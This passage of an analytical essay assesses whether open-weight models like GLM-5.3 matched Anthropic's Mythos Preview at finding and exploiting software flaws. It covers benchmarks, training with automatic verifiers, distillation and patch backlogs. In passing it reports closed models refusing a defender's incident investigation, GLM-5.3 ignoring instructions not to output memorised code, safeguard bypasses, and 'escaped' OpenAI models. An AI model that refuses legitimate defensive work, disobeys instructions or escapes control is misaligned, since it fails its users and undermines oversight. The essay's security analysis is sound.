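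Lambert (2026), a long-standing critic of such warnings, also accepts the comparison. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he stands by an early October post that said GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures". He had earlier said that he didn't expect an open-weight Mythos in 2026, so he was conceding that he had been wrong about the timing. He ran no tests himself, and the concession helped his subsequent argument that an open-weight Mythos in April would have done less harm than people feared. Still, neither he nor Anthropic now disputes that GLM-5.3 is in the same class as Mythos Preview, though they disagree about nearly everything else to do with open weights.

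## What security firms and independent researchers found

In late June 2026, two months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race". The article was mainly about GLM-5.2. When CAISI tested that model and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench a few weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much.

The article made a narrower claim than its headline. Its first sentence, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*, limited the match to "some cybersecurity scenarios". The reporters also cited security researchers who thought GLM-5.2 could find bugs as well as the latest American models but was worse at other tasks. They also mentioned Tulongfeng, a bug-finding tool that the Chinese company 360 Security Technology had just released and described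 as comparable to Mythos.

The researchers probably had in mind two recent tests, *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, and another by the software company Graphistry. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that GLM-5.2 performed on a par with leading American models in both. The American models it named were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were already on general sale.

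By 1 July, coverage was comparing GLM-5.2 with Mythos. Sivesind (2026) wrote in *Alert*, on the security news site SecureWorld, that GLM-5.2 was on a par with one of America's most restricted AI systems at finding vulnerabilities, citing Semgrep's benchmark. That benchmark hadn't tested Mythos, though the joke in its title made the mistake easy to make.

### What Semgrep and Graphistry tested

Semgrep's test covered one kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference. Suppose an online shop shows a customer's invoice at a web address ending in 1041. If the customer changes the number to 1042 and sees someone else's invoice, the shop's program has failed to check whether the customer is allowed to see it. Such flaws are common, but they are hard to spot in code because the mistake is a missing check. They are also a poor test of exploitation, since the attack often requires only changing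 the number.

Semgrep measured each model's precision (the share of its reports that were real flaws) and its recall (the share of the real flaws that it reported). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A low value of either precision or recall pulls the F1 score down. In a later run, for example, GLM-5.2 had a precision of 82.6% and a recall of 16.0%, which gives an F1 of 26.8%. It was usually right when it reported a flaw, but it missed about five out of six flaws.

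These were some of the scores in June:

| Model | Harness | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's own pipeline | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's own pipeline | 53 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simple harness, prompt only | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Simple harness, prompt only | 17 |

GPT-5.5 scored three times as high in Semgrep's pipeline as in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The pipeline lists every point where the application accepts requests, then directs the model to the relevant code. The harness, meaning the software that runs the model, therefore made more difference than the choice of model, and GLM-5.2's two-point lead over Opus 4.6 could easily come from their different harnesses. Semgrep warned that it had run one task on one dataset once, and that this was not a like-for-like comparison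 of the models' abilities.

Semgrep's second run, published in August, gave further reason for caution. GLM-5.2's score fell from 39% to 26.8%, a bigger change than its June lead over either Claude Code set-up. The new GLM-5.3 scored 23.8%, about the same as Opus 4.8, while Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6%. GLM-5.3 had roughly doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, but it showed no sign of improvement at finding these flaws. Semgrep didn't know whether GLM-5.3 was really worse than GLM-5.2 or the lower score was due to chance, and planned more trials.

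Between the two runs, Semgrep checked whether the models were reasoning about the code or only recognising familiar patterns. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed* (2026) describes how the company fixed the flaws that models had reported and scanned the code again. The reports disappeared, as they should if the models had understood the problem. When Semgrep left the flaws in place but renamed the variables and functions, the models still reported most of them.

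Semgrep had five models scan its hardest application five times each. All five missed the same 19 of the 27 known flaws. They found a missing check in code for downloading files, which is the standard example in tutorials, but overlooked the same mistake in code for listing documents.

GLM-5.2 found 14% of the flaws in an average scan and 22% across all five scans, while Opus 4.8 found 14% and 15%. The Chinese model was less consistent but found more flaws in total when run repeatedly. That could suit an attacker, particularly as GLM-5.2 had cost only about $0.17 per real flaw in June.

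Graphistry tested investigation, which is mostly a defender's job. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 puzzles, the best result for an open-weight model and equal to some closed ones, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). Claude Opus solved 35 in a harness Graphistry built. If the puzzles are independent, the gap of seven is about 1.3 standard errors, so the test can't reliably separate the two models, even before accounting for any effect of the harness.

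### Mowshowitz's objection, and what the Journal got right

Mowshowitz called the scenarios in which GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos "the easy ones". In his view, Mythos stood out because it could search for flaws at scale without anyone pointing to them, then combine several unrelated ones into a working exploit. The Journal had also counted Opus 4.8 as a match for Mythos, which rather supports him. Anthropic sold Opus 4.8 to everyone, so the comparison can't have covered the abilities that made Anthropic hold Mythos back.

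Neither Semgrep nor Graphistry had measured exploit building, where the gap was largest. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), gives a count that the official reports leave out. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Mythos Preview's count is about twice that of GLM-5.3 in the Japanese institute's tests, although the two counts may rest on different numbers of attempts. GLM-5.2 reached the top tier on none of the flaws.

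Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do what Mythos did at a similar level of difficulty. This claim is less convincing, because Z.ai's August results put Sol close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ahead of it on ExploitGym. He may have meant the public version with its safeguards on, since he said the same of Fable 5. Both benchmarks also give the model the flaw, so they don't test its ability to find flaws unaided, which he stressed.

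He also rejected the Journal's suggestion that the gap between American and Chinese models was steadily shrinking, and thought it had grown between the releases of DeepSeek's R1 and GLM-5.2. For hacking, AISI later measured a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than for the open-weight models of 2025, so the Journal was probably right that the gap was shrinking. It was also right that GLM-5.2 was good at finding bugs and weaker elsewhere, as the official tests later roughly confirmed. The Journal's headline was still false in June, but by the end of September Anthropic was making a fairly similar claim about GLM-5.3.

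### Small models and the bugs Mythos Preview found

In April, people had made bolder claims about much smaller models. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, gave eight models code containing flaws that Mythos Preview had found. All eight detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A small open model also worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

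AISLE had made the task much easier than Anthropic had, though commentators took this result to mean that Mythos was nothing special. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview the whole program and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. AISLE had picked out the relevant code and, for the OpenBSD flaw, asked the models to consider how two named pieces of code behaved when a sequence number wrapped round to its starting value, which is close to giving away the answer. Even so, only one of the eight models fully recovered this flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*.

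The same essay describes an experiment in which Semgrep removed most of the help. It asked several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to find vulnerabilities in the files that contained the two flaws. No model correctly identified either flaw in any trial. When Semgrep pointed them to the exact function, they still mostly failed. AISLE's results must therefore have depended heavily on its prompts as well as its choice of code.

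Testing a model only on faulty code also fails to reveal false alarms, since a model that calls everything dangerous will find every flaw. One commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum discussion, noted that AISLE's models had flagged the flawed code in 18 of 18 cases but had also raised false alarms on safe code in 12 of 18. At that rate, a program with one flawed function and 999 safe ones would produce about 666 false alarms along with the real flaw.

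AISLE answered part of this criticism with nano-analyzer, a tool that scans an entire codebase, so nobody has to select the code by hand. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that small models using this tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw. They also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is good evidence that a harness can take over much of the searching.

An outside researcher, clearbluejar, then tried nano-analyzer with two open-weight models small enough to run locally. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that both models seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw when they scanned about 50 files. A second run found it, but the tool also passed so many false alarms that the real flaw was hard to pick out. A defender would need people to sort through the list. An attacker would have an easier time, because one real flaw may be enough and a program can discard any report that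 doesn't lead to a crash.

These experiments make it quite plausible that a good harness with a cheap model can find many of the simpler flaws that Mythos Preview found. The FreeBSD flaw, for example, was a common type of mistake that Anthropic called relatively straightforward. The model seems to matter more on harder searches. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at identifying possible flaws, especially from source code.

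AISLE did not test whether its models could build working exploits, and acknowledged that doing so might require a model like Mythos. Its April results are therefore somewhat relevant to the loose reading of Amodei's forecast, under which finding vulnerabilities can be enough to match Mythos, but barely relevant to the strict one.

### Irregular's tests of complete attacks

The security research firm Irregular tested attacks from beginning to end, which the June tests hadn't covered. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 could reverse-engineer programs, corrupt memory and write its own attack tools. But the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. It often got through the first stage and then failed to build on it. It also didn't succeed at any of the open-ended research tasks on real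 targets, though it made some relevant progress.

Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 was roughly comparable in technical skill to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though all three were more reliable and did better at complete attacks. UK AISI had similarly found that GLM-5.2 was further behind on its simulated networks than on short tasks.

In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model used a compromised application to reach internal services, found other routes when a connection failed, and coordinated work on several machines. The model also wrote and repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data.

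That is a real change from zero, but counting scenarios completed "at least once" is generous, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Without a score for Mythos Preview on the same scenarios, the result doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 had matched it, but failing to complete 10 of the 13 doesn't seem to support the strict reading strongly.

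GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Refusals can distort such comparisons, as the safety non-profit SaferAI found when it tested GLM-5.2. SaferAI put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it, so the hacking estimate must rest largely on other models or other people's results.

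For an attacker, how readily a model complies may matter as much as how capable it is. When GLM-5.3 does refuse a request, simple techniques can usually overcome the refusal. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test.

### Code that models remember

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws, but the results were harder to interpret. The researchers added vulnerabilities to open-source code and asked the model to find them. They then used an AI agent to help examine transcripts of the successful runs. Pogorelec reports that in roughly 80% of these runs, code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer.

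Developers train models on huge amounts of public code, so a model may remember what a popular program looked like before a tester planted a flaw in it. It can then find the flaw by comparing the two versions, without understanding why the original code was necessary. For example, if the original has a line that checks the length of a message and the test version doesn't, the missing line is probably the planted flaw.

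Comparing code with a remembered version can reveal a planted flaw, but not one that has been in the software all along, because the remembered version contains the same mistake. A model could therefore do very well on planted flaws and much less well on the unknown ones that made Mythos Preview famous. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent the comparison, since the model has the code in its memory.

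Remembered code contributed to 80% of GLM-5.3's successes in the flaw-finding tests. Sometimes it gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. If it contributed to 40 of 50 successes, for example, the model might have managed anywhere from 10 to all 50 without it. The 80% figure doesn't cover the three completed attack scenarios, so it gives no direct reason to doubt them.

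The rules of those tests did not forbid using remembered code. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so, word for word. A company that uses the model on its own systems would have reason to worry that it might not follow other instructions.

Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so it is hard to know how much this affects comparisons between models. If GLM-5.3 and a closed model both gain ten points from memory, the gap between them stays the same. But if one has seen more of the test code or recalls it better, any lead it has may disappear on new software.

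Private tests reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answers. Dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports results on ten scenarios in which a model had to find and exploit flaws that the testers had discovered themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6. Models are unlikely to have seen a bank's private code, so memorisation probably doesn't explain this result. The result is also more favourable to the Chinese developer than the official tests, in which GLM-5.1's successor, GLM-5.2, only matched Opus 4.6 at hacking.

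Previously unreported flaws are even better evidence, provided the software's maintainers confirm them. By that standard, the new FreeBSD flaws that AISLE's small models found are better evidence than their rediscovery of the one Anthropic had already published.

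## How a follower could reproduce the capability

Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months, apparently without training a new base model. Developers build a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, produces the base model by training it to predict the next token across a huge collection of text and code. For a large model, this occupies many chips for weeks or months. In the second, post-training, the developer makes the base model useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training.

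That is Z.ai's own account, but inventing it would be risky because anyone can download both models and compare their weights. The weights would look unrelated if Z.ai had started from scratch.

Reports disagree about the model's size, but it has 753 billion parameters, according to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*. The 320 billion figure is for a separate model, described on NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie gave 743 billion, KrASIA reported, and SemiAnalysis lists 744 billion as the headline figure for the family and 753 billion as the count in the released files. Those files include an extra layer that speeds up text generation. One layer of this model holds nearly 10 billion parameters, so the extra layer probably accounts for the whole difference.

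### Practice that a program can score

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in what developers call environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task. In one, the model has access to an engineer's computing clusters, internal documents and code. It must find out why a training system is slow, then speed it up without breaking anything. Some of the tasks would take an experienced engineer several days.

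Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build by hand, so it had AI agents turn patterns from real work into new tasks. Another agent attempted each task to confirm that it was solvable. For some tasks, agents also wrote the verifier, the program that scores the result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that a verifier's results counted only if the verifier accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. Z.ai also searched the model's attempts for ways of earning the reward without doing the work. The resulting reward was pass or fail. People still had to do a meaningful part of this work.

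Pass-or-fail scoring teaches a model something only if it sometimes passes. If a model solves a task with probability p, its scores vary by p(1 − p), which is zero when it always fails or always succeeds. GLM-5.2 had solved 29 of 869 tasks in the exploit-building test ExploitGym, or about one in 30. On a task that a model solves once in 30 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

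1 − (29/30)^100 ≈ 97%

Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempt, so it succeeds more often and learns more from further practice. If a model never succeeds, training has no success to reinforce, so a follower needs to start with a fairly good model.

Security tasks have unusually good verifiers, which can check a model's work without anyone having to judge its explanation. A tool called a sanitizer detects illegal uses of memory in a running program. CyberGym, the benchmark for reproducing known flaws, recognises 28 types of crash this way, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A verifier can also check an exploit by testing whether it reads a hidden text.

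A follower would also have plenty of material to train on. CyberGym's 1,507 tasks all come from real flaws that OSS-Fuzz, an automated bug-finding service, found in 188 projects. Developers can adjust the difficulty by changing how much information they give the model about each flaw. In tests, more information raised an older model's success rate from 3.45% to 17.12%. A developer could presumably start with generous hints and gradually remove them.

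Z.ai's score on CyberGym nearly doubled in the six months after GLM-5 came out in February 2026. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists GLM-4.7 at 23.5%, GLM-5 at 43.2% and GLM-5.1 at 68.7%, and Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3.

For GLM-5.3, Z.ai added training data and environments for finding vulnerabilities. It expected the model to get better at finding flaws and reasoning about them, but was surprised when the model also began planning complete multi-stage attacks. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent", which makes it sound more accidental than it was, since the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Automatic scoring is a likely explanation for the jump in exploit building, but Z.ai hasn't confirmed it. The company has described its verifiers only for coding and agent tasks, and hasn't said how it scored the security training.

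Semgrep's test for missing permission checks offers some indirect support for the idea that GLM-5.3's gains came from tasks that are easy to score. These flaws don't crash anything, and a program can't detect one unless somebody has specified who may see what. GLM-5.3 did no better than GLM-5.2 on this test, even though it was far better at building exploits. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single noisy test.

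Even in security, the automatic checks have faults. ExploitBench measured how often a model's successes used the intended flaw, and the share ranged from 36.4% to 83.1% depending on the model. This is less of a problem for training than for testing, because an attack through the wrong flaw still works. Finding new flaws in real software is harder to score, because a crash may be harmless or already known, and somebody has to check. Z.ai used outside security teams for this, and one company, Clouditera Security, submitted 56% of the 2,436 findings in Z.ai's register.

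### A bigger model with weaker exploits

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3. In his launch-day post, *GLM-5.3*, Lambert calls Kimi "more of a pretraining masterpiece" and says Z.ai's strength is post-training, though he admits this is a broad oversimplification.

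Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. But Kimi K3 finished no exploits on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 has the smaller base model, so size can't explain its better result. Extra practice can explain the difference, because it is the only thing Z.ai says it changed between its two models.

Pretraining may still matter a great deal. Moonshot might get an even better attacker by giving Kimi K3 similar practice, since a stronger base model should succeed at more tasks to begin with. Other developers can also work this way. DeepSeek had just improved its V4 Flash model with new post-training on an unchanged architecture, according to noze.

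### Copying from American models

American officials and companies attribute much of China's progress to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses and request metadata. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

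Z.ai wasn't among the three. In June, however, researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegally distilled model, as Axios reported.

The most prominent accusation concerned Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in July that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). AI researchers responded that there was no evidence for this, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

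The release dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about six weeks at most to use it. Moonshot must have done most of the pretraining for such a large model before Fable 5 came out. Copying Fable 5's answers could have improved the final stages of training, but it can't account for the whole model.

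In an advisory on September 8, the National Security Agency and other American agencies also accused six Chinese companies of distillation. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Anthropic has now attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these accusations measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

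China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the September advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures. The argument that distillation is widespread somewhat weakens the denial, but the technique is common. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a developer uses it to make cheaper versions of its own models, but objects to competitors who use fake accounts and break Anthropic's terms.

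Hacking skills matter most to Amodei's forecast, and The Decoder suggested that Chinese developers mostly couldn't have copied them from Claude, because Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests. A collection of Claude's answers would therefore contain few good exploits. That could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits, though Moonshot may not have trained it much for hacking. Mythos Preview would have been even harder to copy, since Anthropic never sold it to the public.

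Lambert also doubts that distillation explains GLM-5.3. A developer can't obtain training environments, the systems to run them at scale or the algorithms to combine them just by copying another model's answers. Anthropic's February report describes developers using a stronger model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks, which partly meets his objection. DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers, and those grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Distillation and practice therefore overlap. Distillation may well have improved the general coding skills that Z.ai's models started with, but practice is the better explanation for the sudden gain in exploits.

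### Other things a follower can borrow

Chinese developers publish many of their methods, which lets them build on one another's work. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai trained the model of that name and adopted a form of sparse attention from DeepSeek. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. With L tokens, comparing all of them takes work proportional to L². DeepSeek's method uses a quick search to select the k most relevant earlier tokens for each token, so the main comparison takes work proportional to L × k. The search still takes work proportional to L², and for GLM-5.2 Z.ai reduced that work by reusing each selection across four layers of the model. At a million tokens, this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9. This helps with security practice because an agent working on an exploit for hours accumulates a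 very long record.

Followers can also buy training material. Lambert reports that American data companies are selling it to Chinese labs, possibly including the same environments that American developers use. He is very unsure how large this market is.

Knowing that the capability is achievable helps too, though the effect is hard to measure. Before April, a developer deciding how much computing power to spend on exploit training had to guess whether it would work. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview showed every developer that it could. But if Z.ai really was surprised by how well GLM-5.3 planned attacks, it can't have been following a very precise plan.

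Lambert gives most weight to a simpler factor, release timing. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and Chinese developers use those months to keep improving. Release dates therefore make Chinese developers look closer to the American ones than they are.

### Fewer chips

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated in November that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At that ratio, a training run that takes a month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

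The estimate compares two sites rather than whole countries, and a Chinese developer may have other sources of chips. Z.ai has said it trained some of its models on Huawei chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300s, which are subject to American export controls.

Followers are also short of money. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Lambert cites reports that it has since reached $1 billion a year, but Anthropic's annualised revenue in August was 65 times that.

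Z.ai saved money by reusing its base model, and GLM-5.3 activates only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. But Z.ai says it used more computing power on post-training than before, without saying how much. Reinforcement learning takes more computing power as tasks get longer, because a six-hour attempt may produce only a single pass or fail result. Z.ai reduced the waste by training on each attempt separately instead of waiting for a whole batch to finish. It still has to run the attempts, and American developers can afford many more of them.

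Consistent with this, Z.ai found that the closer a test came to complete exploitation, the more GLM-5.3 had improved on GLM-5.2 and the further it still was behind the best American models. A follower with fewer chips can reach the level of an April model by August, but by then the leader has advanced further by using the same kind of training on a larger scale.

### Which skills are likely to spread first

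A developer can catch up at exploits without catching up in general. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but only four months behind in hacking. GLM-5.3 also looks uneven. It scored 42.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, below some older Grok and Claude Opus models. Lambert thinks it is probably narrower than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because those companies have to serve many kinds of customers while Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable uses.

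The evidence is mixed on whether hacking generally spreads faster than other abilities. CAISI puts the lag for hacking only two months shorter than the lag for general ability, and the estimates from AISI and Epoch AI suggest it is longer. However, GLM-5.2 completed no browser exploits in the official tests, and two months later GLM-5.3 completed almost as many as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's count. Amodei's range resembles estimates of the general gap, which average across abilities and are a poor guide to a skill that a developer can practise millions of times with automatic scoring.

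It may be a better guide to attacks on whole networks, which the strict reading of the forecast also requires. A program can check whether the attacker reached the final goal, but each attempt is long and a weak model almost never succeeds. Developers can reward intermediate steps, as AISI's 32-step scale would allow. A realistic company with defenders who notice and respond is much harder to simulate, and training without those defenders doesn't reward a model for staying hidden.

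## What happened to attacks and patches

If Amodei was right about security, defenders should have fixed many flaws before a free equivalent of Mythos Preview existed, and attacks should have increased once it did. Defenders fixed flaws at a record rate but found them much faster than they could fix them. AI-assisted attacks rose from September 2026, shortly after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. However, the attacks investigators have described in most detail used familiar methods and relied mainly on DeepSeek's models.

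### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview in roughly a month. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed the 271 it found in Firefox, but Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

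Anthropic published fuller figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The table covers flaws rated high or critical, as of 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had assessed it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
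| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

Checks of Mythos Preview's reports, nearly all done by six outside security firms, found that 91% of the flaws were real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Just 14% of the reported flaws were fixed. Across all severity levels, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reports, or about 6%.

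The low rate was partly due to timing. By convention, people who find a flaw give the maintainers 90 days to fix it before making it public, and Anthropic was still early in that period. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing the fixes, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. But several maintainers told the company they were badly short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

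Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had patches, so it would rise as maintainers finished the slower ones.

For open-source software, then, checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. Before the maintainers could start on a fix, somebody usually had to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already existed and write a report. Companies moved faster on their own code. In three weeks, customers using Claude Security, an Anthropic tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws with the weaker Claude Opus 4.7. They didn't have to wait for volunteers, though their flaws may also have been easier to fix.

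In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. The totals contain a small discrepancy. Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws and had another 827 confirmed ones waiting, for a total of 1,357. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094, and adding the 175 apparently severe flaws that Anthropic reported without review gives 1,269. The other 88 could be flaws that Mythos Preview rated as less serious and people later upgraded, so the discrepancy is hardly evidence of anything improper. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is also normal, though outsiders could not check most of the 10,000 flaws for themselves.

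The backlog matters because there was little time to fix the flaws before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A maintainer needed a report by 30 May to have the usual 90 days before that release. On 22 May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed severe flaws, and nobody had assessed another 4,450 that Mythos Preview considered severe. The roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) had at most 87 days before the release.

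In September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June. By October, anyone could download GLM-5.3. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than 1,000 flaws that month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

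A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench results showed that it had become good at building attacks from patches. A burst of patches could therefore increase the danger to a hospital that installs updates only every few months.

The biggest security scare of October turned out fairly well at first. On the 21st, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK. This supports Amodei's view that defenders benefit from finding flaws first, though the researchers used other companies'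 models rather than Anthropic's. Lambert took reports that emergency responders were overstretched that month as a sign that the system was working.

### When safeguards stopped a defender

The preparation window helps defenders only if they can use the closed models for defense. In July, closed American models refused to help Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigate the break-in by OpenAI's escaped models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*.

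Investigators have to show a model the intruder's commands and code. A filter for attack material will tend to block such requests, since they are hard to distinguish from an attacker's. Investigating mostly takes skills other than building exploits, and GLM-5.2 had done well on Graphistry's investigation puzzles. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, which keeps the details of a breach private.

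This is only one case, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models. Developers can also reduce the problem without publishing weights. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. But this helps only organisations approved before an attack, and small ones probably won't have applied. Withholding models and filtering requests therefore hinders some defenders, which Amodei's argument from the forecast leaves out. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems as well as attack others.

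### The rise in attacks

British and American agencies reported more AI-assisted attacks in the autumn, but gave few numbers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC blamed freely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer illicit access to models running on someone else's servers, so part of the rise may be unrelated to open weights.

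A hacking framework is a harness for attacks. The operator sets a goal, and the model splits it into steps, runs tools, reads the results and decides what to try next, often against many targets at once. The best-known framework, ARTEX, came out in July as a free tool for testing an organisation's defences and works with whichever model the operator chooses.

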